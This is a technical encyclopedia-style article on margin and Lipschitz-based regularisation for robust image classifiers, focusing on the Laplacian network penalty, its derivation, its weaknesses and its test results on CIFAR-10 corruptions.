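# Layer-wise margin and boundary regularisation for robust deep networks

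## Margins, Lipschitz constants and the perturbations a classifier faces

Layer-wise margin and boundary regularisation is a group of methods for training neural networks to sort images or other inputs into a fixed set of classes. A regulariser is a penalty or constraint added to training to encourage some property besides a good fit to the data. These methods aim for robustness, meaning that a small disturbance to the input or to the network's internal values should not change the prediction. Ordinary training controls only the network's final output, while these methods also try to control how far apart the classes are in the hidden layers before it.

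*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to prominence by showing that accurate image classifiers fail on pictures with changes that people can hardly see. An average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to turn correct answers into wrong ones for AlexNet, a leading image network of the time. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

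### How a deep classifier reaches a decision

A deep classifier is a composition of functions called layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. This function is usually ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden layer's output is the example's representation at that layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

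Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. Softmax turns the scores f_i into probabilities, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j), and the loss for an example of class y is −log p_y, which approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. This loss depends only on the network's scores at the training example itself, so it can be tiny even if a small perturbation of the input would change the predicted class.

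In one special case, gradient descent on this loss does push the classes apart by itself. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, cite proofs that linear networks on separable data converge to the solution with the widest gap. But the shortfall shrinks only as 1/log t after t training steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In practice ordinary training never reaches that solution, which is why people add penalties.

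### Three margins

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The input margin of a correctly classified example x is its distance from that boundary:

m(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f_y(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ) for some class j ≠ y.

Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

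The output margin is the difference of scores f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x), which takes one forward pass to compute. The hidden-layer margin lies between the input and output margins. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) treat the representation at a hidden layer as the input to the remaining layers and measure its distance from the decision boundary those layers define.

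Of the three margins, only the input margin m(x) directly measures robustness to input changes. No perturbation shorter than m(x) can change the prediction, and some perturbation of about that length does change it. Training can increase the other two just by rescaling the network's weights. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 makes every output margin 1,000 times larger but does not move the decision boundary.

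Rescaling can also inflate the margin at a hidden layer. Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, one can scale up a hidden representation and scale down the next layer's weights by the same factor without changing the function the classifier computes. The margin at the last hidden layer can therefore grow without limit while the input margin stays arbitrarily small, as An, Hayat and colleagues point out in *Contractive Rectifier Networks for Nonlinear Maximum Margin Classification* (2015). To prevent this, they proposed hidden layers that never enlarge distances. For the same reason, *Pairwise Margin Maximization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) normalises the features before enlarging a margin at the last layer. Normalising removes only the crudest form of the problem, because nonlinear layers still distort distances unevenly. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) warns that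 a wide margin in feature space need not mean a wide one in input space.

A network can have a large output margin on an image that lies close to its decision boundary. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) moved a 32-by-32-pixel colour image from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset towards the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-56 and tracked the output margin. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A second network, with a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change, had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

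Training directly on the input margin is difficult because the exact margin of a ReLU network can be hard to compute. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network is linear and the closed formula above applies. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the formula gives the exact margin whenever the decision boundary is nearer to x than the edge of the linear region around x. When the edge is nearer, the distance to it is only a lower bound on the margin, and finding the exact value requires searching neighbouring regions. This search can be large because n units have up to 2^n on–off patterns.

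*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that deciding whether a successful perturbation exists within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Approximating the smallest successful perturbation can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute changes, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest one unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about nine. These results concern the worst case, and exact answers remain possible for small networks or favourable inputs, but for large networks one works with bounds.

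### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest K for which

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two points. A linear layer's biases cancel when we subtract one output from another, so its constant depends only on the weight matrix W. This constant is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm and written ‖W‖. ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart.

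Constants multiply along a chain. If g₁ stretches distances by at most K₁ and g₂ by at most K₂, then

‖g₂(g₁(u)) − g₂(g₁(v))‖ ≤ K₂‖g₁(u) − g₁(v)‖ ≤ K₂K₁‖u − v‖.

Repeating the step gives the product bound ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets out the proof and extends it to other architectures. A residual block, which computes x + φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. The approach does not cover standard transformers, because the local Lipschitz constant of their self-attention layers grows with the size of the input and has no global limit.

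*Parseval Networks* (2017) raises the concern that the bound can grow exponentially with depth. If each of ten layers doubles distances, the bound allows the network to stretch them by a factor of 1,024. Computing the bound takes little compute, since a short iterative routine estimates each spectral norm. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but notes that it can be far too pessimistic.

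The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than a network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second does the reverse, with ReLU between them. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but the scalings cancel and the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the direction one layer stretches most is often not the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant instead is NP-hard even with two layers, as *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes.

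Many methods therefore use a local Lipschitz constant, which applies only to points near given examples. It depends mainly on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at x is the largest factor by which the network stretches an infinitesimally small step away from x.

### From a hidden margin to an input margin

A network f can be split at a hidden layer so that f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the layers up to that point and h is the rest. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant at most K and that the representation g(x) lies at distance d from the decision boundary of h.

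Now take any perturbation δ that carries x to the decision boundary. The representation g(x + δ) then lies on the hidden boundary, so it is at least d away from g(x). The early layers can have moved it by at most K‖δ‖. Hence

d ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖, and so ‖δ‖ ≥ d/K.

This holds for every such δ, including the shortest, so the input margin is at least d/K. An and colleagues proved the case K = 1 for their contractive networks, in which the input margin is at least as large as the hidden margin.

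A hidden-layer margin of d = 10 guarantees an input margin of 0.1 if the earlier layers can stretch distances a hundredfold (K = 100), or 5 if they can at most double them (K = 2). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A perturbation of length 5 changes each value by about 23 such steps. The same hidden margin therefore gives a useful guarantee at the input only if the earlier layers do not stretch distances much.

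Rescaling the representation also leaves d/K unchanged, because scaling it up by 1,000 multiplies both d and K by 1,000. A penalty that enlarges d without constraining K may therefore not make the classifier more robust to input perturbations, while one that shrinks K may also shrink d.

The ratio d/K is only a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the prediction, so a small value does not prove that a network is fragile. The product bound may overstate K. In the toy network, a margin of 10 after the second layer would give a guarantee of 0.1, although the true constant would give 10. The nearest point on the hidden boundary may also be one that no actual image maps to. A local constant helps with the overestimate of K, but if it is valid only within distance r of x, the guarantee becomes the smaller of r and d/K. If the network is split at its output, the same reasoning turns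 an output margin into a certificate, which is the method behind Parseval networks and their 1-Lipschitz successors.

### Noise, rounding and attack

*Laplacian networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2021) tests a classifier against three kinds of disturbance, and robustness to one does not imply robustness to the others.

The simplest test of robustness to random noise and image corruptions adds an independent Gaussian random number to each pixel value. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average squared size of the signal divided by that of the noise, so a higher SNR means weaker noise. It is usually given in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Lassance and colleagues report values such as 15 and 33 without units. If these are decibels, the noise typically has about a sixth of the signal's amplitude at 15 and about a forty-fifth at 33.

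Cameras and weather distort images in other ways. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a benchmark of fifteen such corruptions, each at five levels of severity. It includes three types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four types of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Disturbances of the second kind begin inside the network. Quantisation stores weights or activations, the numbers that layers pass on, with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 5 cuts memory about sixfold and leaves 32 distinct values, so each weight has a rounding error. Hardware may also lose activations, which Lassance and colleagues simulate by setting each one to zero with a probability of 25% or 40% after every block of layers. An input margin gives no direct guarantee against these errors, since the image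 has not changed. A hidden-layer margin is more relevant, because the prediction stays the same, regardless of K, if an error moves the representation by less than d and the later layers are intact. This guarantee doesn't cover rounding in the later layers' weights, which moves the boundary.

Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of a large input margin, because adversarial attacks look for the worst direction instead of a random one. Near a flat boundary, a random step in n dimensions typically moves only 1/√n of its length towards the boundary. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, that is 1/28. Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Adversarial changes averaging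 0.058 caused a 100% error rate.

Three attacks recur in the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). It takes one step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats smaller steps of this sort and, after each, pulls the image back inside the permitted distance from the original.
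- DeepFool has no preset limit. It replaces the scores with their linear approximation, moves to the nearest tie that the approximation predicts, and repeats until the class changes. The length of the total move is an upper bound on the input margin.

The limit for FGSM and PGD is often written as ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every value change by up to eight steps, which on a CIFAR-10 image allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An accuracy "under PGD" means little without settings such as this limit. Lassance and colleagues run 20 PGD iterations in two of their tests, but with a limit of 0.01 in one and 8/255 in the other.

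These attacks are white-box when they use the target network's own gradients. A black-box attack does not use them. For instance, the attacker can build the perturbation on another network and hope that it also fools the target, which it does fairly often. When Szegedy and colleagues built examples against a network with layers of 200 units, 20.3% of them also fooled the one with layers of 100.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a perturbed version that raises the loss. It aims to find weights that minimise the average of max_{‖δ‖≤ε} loss(f(x + δ), y), but has to approximate the inner maximum with an attack such as PGD. Brau and colleagues explain that it therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness.

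Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It can only overestimate the share that withstand every perturbation of the size allowed, because the attack may miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification. This can happen through gradient masking, where the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding one. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which there is a proof that no perturbation of that size changes the classification, so any error is an underestimate.

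## Laplacian networks: keeping the distance between classes steady across layers

A margin at a hidden layer protects the input only if the layers before it do not stretch distances much. Laplacian networks are image classifiers trained with a penalty meant to limit this stretching. The penalty grows when the similarity between examples of different classes changes from one ReLU layer to the next. Lassance and colleagues first posted the method in 2018 and published a revised journal version in 2021. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities between examples.

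A network that fits its training set perfectly has to separate every pair of examples with different labels, including pairs that start out close together. If it does this by stretching the space between them, a small change to an image can become a large change in the scores. A network can also squeeze the classes towards each other, which leaves little margin. The penalty is meant to discourage both stretching and squeezing.

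### Slope within a radius

Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, define robustness with two numbers, a slope α and a radius r. A network function f is α-robust over a set of points R if

‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖ ≤ α‖ε‖ for every x in R and every ε with ‖ε‖ < r.

This is a local Lipschitz condition. In practice R is the training set, since those are the only examples available during training.

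The definition converts an output margin into an input margin. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output probabilities form a one-hot vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Two one-hot vectors lie √2 apart, so each is √2/2, or about 0.71, from the midpoint, where the two classes tie. By the d/K argument, the guaranteed input margin is about 0.71/α, provided r is at least that large.

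The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) shows how slope and radius trade off. With training points at −10 and 10, the function is almost flat around both, so the smallest valid α is close to zero when the radius r is small. This α rises sharply once r approaches 10, because the neighbourhoods of the training points then extend into the steep region around 0.

A function can satisfy the definition without having a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, one that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between two training points is α-robust with α = 0 for any radius up to half the distance between them. Lassance and colleagues allow such jumps on purpose, because a global limit on the Lipschitz constant can prevent a function from fitting the training data. If distance is measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, two different one-hot vectors are 1 apart, so a function needs a constant of at least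 4 to fit two images that are 0.25 apart and have different labels. On the image datasets they examined, a limit below about 4 would keep the training error from reaching zero. This figure assumes one-hot outputs, and scaling the outputs down would lower the constant required.

To estimate α for trained networks, they added 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise to each of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the steepest change at each radius. The ordinary network reached the highest slope, at the smallest radius. The Laplacian network levelled off at a lower slope and a larger radius, though a network trained on PGD examples levelled off at a still lower slope. These estimates are lower bounds, because random noise rarely points in the steepest direction.

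### From the definition to steady distances

A slope limit on the whole network is hard to enforce directly, so the method works layer by layer. *Structural Robustness* gives a sufficient condition. Suppose each layer ℓ has slope at most α_ℓ ≤ 1 around the training representations, within a radius of r times the product of the earlier layers' limits. The whole network is then α-robust within r, where α is the product of all the limits. The radius can shrink from layer to layer because a perturbation shorter than r leaves the first layer shorter than α₁r, so the second layer only has to meet its limit within that distance.

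The Laplacian penalty rests on a weaker condition, one that is necessary but not sufficient. Let x and x′ be the inputs to a layer g from two examples of different classes, less than r apart. Setting ε = x′ − x in the definition gives

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ α‖x′ − x‖.

So α must be at least the greatest stretch among all such pairs. Lassance and colleagues aim for α = 1 throughout because choosing a separate α for every layer would be awkward. They therefore design the penalty to keep distances between examples of different classes roughly constant, on average, from layer to layer.

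This last step does not quite follow. With α = 1, the inequality forbids stretching but allows shrinking, so a layer that halves every distance satisfies it while violating the property. The objection to shrinking comes from the separate aim of preserving a margin. The inequality also applies to the worst pair within distance r, whereas the property concerns the average over all pairs. Neither α-robustness nor steady average distances therefore guarantees the other. The derivation is better read as motivation for the penalty, and the evidence for the method has to come mostly from tests.

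### Computing the penalty

Training processes the images in batches, of 100 in these experiments. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. After each ReLU, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of representations, M[i, j] = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖). ReLU leaves no negative entries, so every similarity lies between 0 and 1. These numbers are the edge weights of the similarity graph.
2. Form the Laplacian L = D − M, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of M.
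3. For each class c, take the label signal s_c, which is 1 for the examples of that class and 0 for the others, and compute its smoothness σ(s_c) = s_cᵀ Lᵐ s_c for a chosen power m.
4. Between each ReLU layer and the next, add up |σ_ℓ(s_c) − σ_{ℓ−1}(s_c)| over the classes. Average these sums over the steps between layers to get Δ.
5. Train on the cross-entropy plus γΔ, where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay stays in place.

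For m = 1 the smoothness has a simple meaning:

sᵀLs = Σ_{i<j} M[i, j] (s[i] − s[j])².

The squared difference is 0 for two examples with the same label value and 1 otherwise, so the sum is the total similarity between one class and the rest. A smaller value means better-separated classes. The formula in the journal version counts each pair twice because it runs over ordered pairs, while the matrix product counts it once. The factor of two makes no practical difference because γ can absorb it.

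In a batch with two examples of class A and two of class B, the four similarities across the classes at some layer might be 0.6 (A₁ with B₁), 0.5 (A₁ with B₂), 0.5 (A₂ with B₁) and 0.4 (A₂ with B₂). Their sum, 2.0, is the smoothness of each class's label signal at m = 1. If the sum falls to 0.5 at the next layer, each signal's smoothness changes by 1.5 and the penalty for that step is 3.0. If the sum instead falls to 1.6 or rises to 2.4, the penalty is 0.8.

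For m = 2, first multiply L by the label signal. The entry of Ls for each example is its total similarity to the other class, with a minus sign for examples outside the signal's class. For class A the entries are 1.1, 0.9, −1.1 and −0.9. Since L is symmetric, sᵀL²s is the sum of their squares:

1.21 + 0.81 + 1.21 + 0.81 = 4.04.

The result for class B is the same. Similarities within a class cancel at both powers, so the network can gather the members of a class or scatter them. Lassance and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the penalty to act only on the boundary between classes. From m = 3 onwards, similarities within a class no longer cancel.

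The published descriptions differ in when they take the absolute value. The journal's formula takes the absolute change in smoothness for each class and then adds these changes, as in step 4. The pseudocode in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020), adds the smoothness of all classes before taking the absolute change. The results agree with two classes but can differ with three. Suppose that the similarity between classes A and B falls by 1 while that between A and C rises by 1. At m = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2, and the pseudocode gives 0 because the changes cancel.

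All the main experiments used m = 2. The weight γ was 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on both CIFAR-100 and a reduced-size version of ImageNet. This hundredfold difference may be only notational. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega multiply the penalty by γᵐ in their 2019 poster, *Bounding Indicator Function Smoothness for Neural Networks Robustness*, and the 2018 preprint does the same with γ = 0.01, which gives 0.0001 at m = 2. If the values for the other two datasets follow that older convention, the effective weight was the same on all three.

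Even with a weight of 0.0001, the penalty is strong enough to affect training, because the smoothness values are large. Consider a batch with ten examples from each of ten classes, in which every similarity across classes is 0.5. The smoothness of each label signal at m = 2 is then 22,500. If one layer lowers all those similarities to 0.4, the smoothness falls to 14,400, a change of 8,100 per class. The total over ten classes is 81,000, or 8.1 after weighting. Averaged over sixteen steps between layers, this adds about 0.5 to the loss. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

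Training a Laplacian network is also fairly fast. On CIFAR-10, Lassance and colleagues report 81 seconds per pass through the training set, compared with 47 for ordinary training and 369 for adversarial training with PGD.

### The argument for higher powers

The power m comes from graph signal processing, which extends Fourier analysis to graphs. The eigenvectors of L take the place of waves, and the eigenvalues λ_k take the place of frequencies. A signal that changes little between similar examples consists mostly of low frequencies. If ŝ_k is the component of s along the k-th eigenvector, then

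sᵀLᵐs = Σ_k λ_kᵐ ŝ_k².

The bandwidth of s is the highest frequency at which it has a nonzero component. As m grows, that frequency comes to dominate the sum, so the quantity

BW_m(s) = (sᵀLᵐs / sᵀs)^(1/m)

approaches the bandwidth. Lassance and colleagues connect this to a theorem by Aamir Anis and colleagues about label signals. As the number of labelled examples grows, the bandwidth of a label signal converges to the highest density of data found in the region where the classes overlap. Classes that overlap only where data are sparse have a low bandwidth, which makes smoothness a sensible measure of separation and suggests that higher powers measure it better.

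The theorem gives little reason to choose m = 2 in particular. If the similarity within each class of the four-example batch is 0.9, the bandwidth of the label signal is about 2.85, but the estimate is 1.00 at m = 1, 1.42 at m = 2 and still only 2.05 at m = 10. The theorem also concerns the limit of very many examples, whereas each graph here has 100. Lassance and colleagues chose m = 2 because its results were close to the best among the values they tried.

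A more basic advantage of squaring is that it gives extra weight to examples that resemble many members of other classes. If the four similarities change from 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the total is still 2.0, so the penalty at m = 1 is zero, even though A₁ and B₁ now point in the same direction. At m = 2, the smoothness of each class rises from 4.04 to 5.0, and the penalty is 1.92.

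This choice weakens the original argument, however. In the preprint's plots of smoothness against depth, averaged over 100 batches, each version of the penalty flattened the curve for the power m it used. But Lassance and colleagues note that the effect of training with m = 2 was hard to see when they measured smoothness with m = 1. The m = 1 measure is the plain total of similarities between classes, so it is the closest to the average distance that the method is supposed to hold steady. Any robustness the m = 2 networks gained may therefore have come from something other than steadier average distances.

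Earlier experiments with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 also gave the team a reason to track smoothness, because the way it changed across layers depended on how well the network was trained. Rosar Kos Lassance then measured the gap in smoothness between the last two representations, using 50 training images per class. A straight-line fit on this gap accounted for 68% of the variation in test accuracy when the amount of training data varied, and 84% when the width of the network varied. Rosar Kos Lassance warns in the thesis that the correlation may be a by-product of poor experimental design. The experiments also measured accuracy on clean images rather than resistance to perturbations.

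### What the penalty leaves free

The penalty depends on how much smoothness changes between layers, not on its level. If every similarity between classes is 0.9 at every layer, the penalty is zero although the classes are barely separated. Lassance and colleagues write that the method maintains a minimum margin by keeping smoothness small at each layer, but no term in the loss directly penalises large smoothness. Only the cross-entropy pushes the classes apart, and the penalty discourages increases in separation between layers as much as decreases, so at best it preserves a margin that already exists.

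A related method does enlarge the separation. *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures* (Bontonou, Lassance et al., 2019) replaces cross-entropy with the smoothness of the label signals at the network's output. Each pair of examples from different classes that the graph connects adds exp(−a‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖) to the loss, with a fixed a > 0, so training drives such pairs apart. The outputs have unit length because the network could otherwise lower the loss by spreading all of them out, regardless of class. A separate classifier, such as a vote among the ten nearest training examples, then assigns the label.

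On CIFAR-10, this loss gave a test error of about 5.5%, against 5.1% for cross-entropy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it did slightly better with the nearest-neighbour vote, at 3.3% against 3.7%. Image corruptions on CIFAR-10 caused about a tenth fewer extra errors than with cross-entropy. Bontonou and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. Their loss also acts only at the output, so it does not stop the earlier layers from stretching distances to achieve the separation.

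The Laplacian penalty covers the intermediate layers, but it sums the absolute changes in smoothness, so it does not favour gradual change over sudden change. If smoothness never rises from one layer to the next, this sum equals the difference between the first value and the last. A fall from 2.0 to 0.5 contributes 1.5 per class whether it happens in a single layer or in ten steps of 0.15. Squaring each change would favour gradual change, since the single jump would contribute 2.25 and the ten small steps 0.225 in total.

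Cosine similarity creates a further gap between the theory and the algorithm, because it measures angles and ignores lengths. One benefit is that a network cannot lower the penalty by rescaling its representations, whereas rescaling can inflate a hidden-layer margin. But a layer can also multiply every representation, and therefore its own slope, by 1,000 without changing the penalty.

Even for representations of equal length, the penalty is a poor measure of stretching. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If a layer reduces a pair's similarity from 0.9998 to 0.5, their distance grows fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1. A drop from 0.5 to 0 increases the distance by a factor of only 1.41, yet both changes contribute about 0.5 to the penalty at m = 1. Pairs that start very close together force α to be large, but the penalty gives their stretching no special weight.

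The penalty also does not prevent individual pairs from collapsing. In the four-example batch, suppose the next layer makes A₁ identical to B₁ and A₂ identical to B₂, with no similarity between the two groups. The four between-class similarities become 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their total is still 2.0, so the penalty at m = 1 is zero. At m = 2 the smoothness goes from 4.04 to 4.0, and the penalty is only 0.08. No later layer could then tell the two classes apart. Cross-entropy would prevent this outcome for the training images.

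The comparison also appears to leave out the raw image. The journal's algorithm loops over only the ReLU outputs and divides by one less than their number, which is the number of steps between them. The preprint's formula compares a layer's input with its output, so applying it to the first layer would include the image, but the preprint's appendix also places the measurements after each ReLU. On this reading, the regulariser does not tie the first hidden representation to distances between images. The first layer could stretch small differences a hundredfold without penalty if the later layers then held the result perfectly steady.

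The final scores also lie outside the comparison, because they come from a linear layer with no ReLU after it. Two unit-length representations with a similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, and a final layer with large weights can turn that distance into a difference of 20 between their scores. A network trained to keep its similarities steady can therefore still stretch distances in the first and last layers.

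### How far apart real images are

How much these gaps matter depends partly on the distances between real images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which is also the measure usually used to limit FGSM and PGD attacks.

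| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Typical attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the attack limit, so no perturbed image can be within that limit of images from two classes.

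Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists when any two classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input x to the nearest point of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. At an example of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving by r or less changes each score by at most 1, so no other score can fall below the score for y. The slope of each score is 1/r, or about 9.4 for CIFAR-10. The proof assumes complete knowledge of where each class lies, and it does not show that training would find such a function.

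This supports the α-and-r definition by showing that a limited slope around the data is compatible with perfect accuracy. It gives less support to the derivation of the penalty, because the necessary condition applies only to pairs of examples from different classes within distance r of each other. CIFAR-10 training images contain no such pairs for any r below 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack limit, so the condition places no constraint on the network at the input. *Structural Robustness* also found that a negligible share of pairs were closer than 0.3. The penalty therefore acts mostly on pairs much further apart than any perturbation it is meant to guard against.

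Yang and colleagues' measurements also weaken one reason for keeping smoothness from falling too quickly. Lassance and colleagues argue that the classes in most problems cannot be separated exactly, so a network that drives smoothness close to zero has probably overfitted. In these four datasets the classes are separated, apart from a few faulty images. The datasets are finite, so the full range of possible images may still contain overlaps, but any overlaps are too rare to show up in the test sets.

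Keeping the distance between two examples steady also does little to control how a layer behaves between them. Suppose that two examples are 1 apart both before and after a layer. The layer could make the whole change within the first hundredth of the way between them, a hundredfold local stretch, and the penalty would still be zero. Each batch also covers few directions, since the differences among 100 images span at most 99 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Later batches add other directions, but only through differences between whole images rather than the small steps an attacker takes.

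Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty controls distortion only in the directions of training examples, so they combine it with Parseval training, which limits the slope in every direction by keeping each layer's Lipschitz constant small. In slides for the 2019 work, they describe both as soft constraints, the Laplacian penalty around the boundary region and Parseval training everywhere. In the guarantee d/K, Parseval training would keep K small while the Laplacian penalty would stop the hidden margin d from collapsing.

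Dividing the work between the Laplacian penalty and a Lipschitz constraint is sensible, and probably the best argument for the method, but the protection against small steps in arbitrary directions would then come from the Lipschitz constraint. The two also conflict, because the Lipschitz constraint favours shrinking distances while the Laplacian penalty favours keeping them constant. On CIFAR-10, the combination did better than either method alone in most of the tests with noisy or attacked images. It did worse than the Laplacian penalty alone when Lassance and colleagues disturbed the network's weights and activations, and they suggest this conflict as a possible cause.

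## Laplacian networks under image corruptions and adversarial attacks

The derivation of the Laplacian penalty has gaps, so the case for the method depends on how the trained networks handle disturbed images. In the 2018 preprint, Lassance and colleagues tested the networks with Gaussian noise, the FGSM and DeepFool attacks, five-bit weights and lost activations. They later added image corruptions, PGD, attacks transferred between networks, and two more datasets.

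Most of the tests compare four versions of PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network: one with ordinary training, one with Parseval training, one with the Laplacian penalty and one with both. The team trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data and usually averaged the results over ten runs. They left out data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training set, because it can interfere with corruptions such as elastic distortion.

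This choice makes the networks easier to compare, but all four are weaker than they could be. The ordinary network misclassified 11.9% of clean test images. Lassance and colleagues also tried several penalty weights and kept the best for this network and dataset. They don't mention a separate validation set. If they chose the weights on the test images, the results will look somewhat better than they should.

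### The slope around training images

Lassance and colleagues first tested whether the penalty lowers the local Lipschitz constant α. For 1,000 training images, they drew 100 samples of uniform noise and estimated the smallest α that held within each radius. The Laplacian network allowed smaller values of α as the radius grew. Parseval training also gave a lower slope than ordinary training at large radii, but its slope climbed quickly at small ones. They concluded that Parseval training still allows sharp transitions close to the training images.

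In *Structural Robustness*, Lassance and colleagues found that ranking the methods by slope gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy under Gaussian noise. This is some evidence that slope tracks robustness to noise, but little evidence that it tracks robustness to attacks, because both measurements use random perturbations. The slope α can also fall because a network's probabilities become less extreme, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

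### Fifteen corruptions

The corruption benchmark is a more direct test, since it counts mistakes. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified, averaged over the five severity levels. The last column shows how far each corruption moves an image at the highest severity, as a median cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) multiplied by 1,000.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Parseval | Laplacian | Both | Distance |
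|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 11.9 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 12.8 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 48 | 50 | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Shot noise | 39 | 40 | 32 | 29 | 16 |
| Impulse noise | 41 | 42 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Defocus blur | 24 | 22 | 26 | 24 | 5 |
| Glass blur | 56 | 59 | 54 | 51 | 24 |
| Motion blur | 30 | 28 | 32 | 30 | 15 |
| Zoom blur | 30 | 27 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| Snow | 29 | 27 | 28 | 25 | 15 |
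| Frost | 32 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Fog | 20 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 51 |
| Brightness | 13 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Contrast | 31 | 30 | 41 | 41 | 57 |
| Elastic distortion | 25 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Pixelation | 31 | 30 | 26 | 26 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 3 |
| Mean of the fifteen | 32 | 31 | 31 | 29 | – |

On average, the Laplacian penalty barely helped. It lowered the error on seven corruptions, raised it on seven and left one unchanged. Combining it with Parseval training worked better, reducing the error rate by about two percentage points compared with ordinary training.

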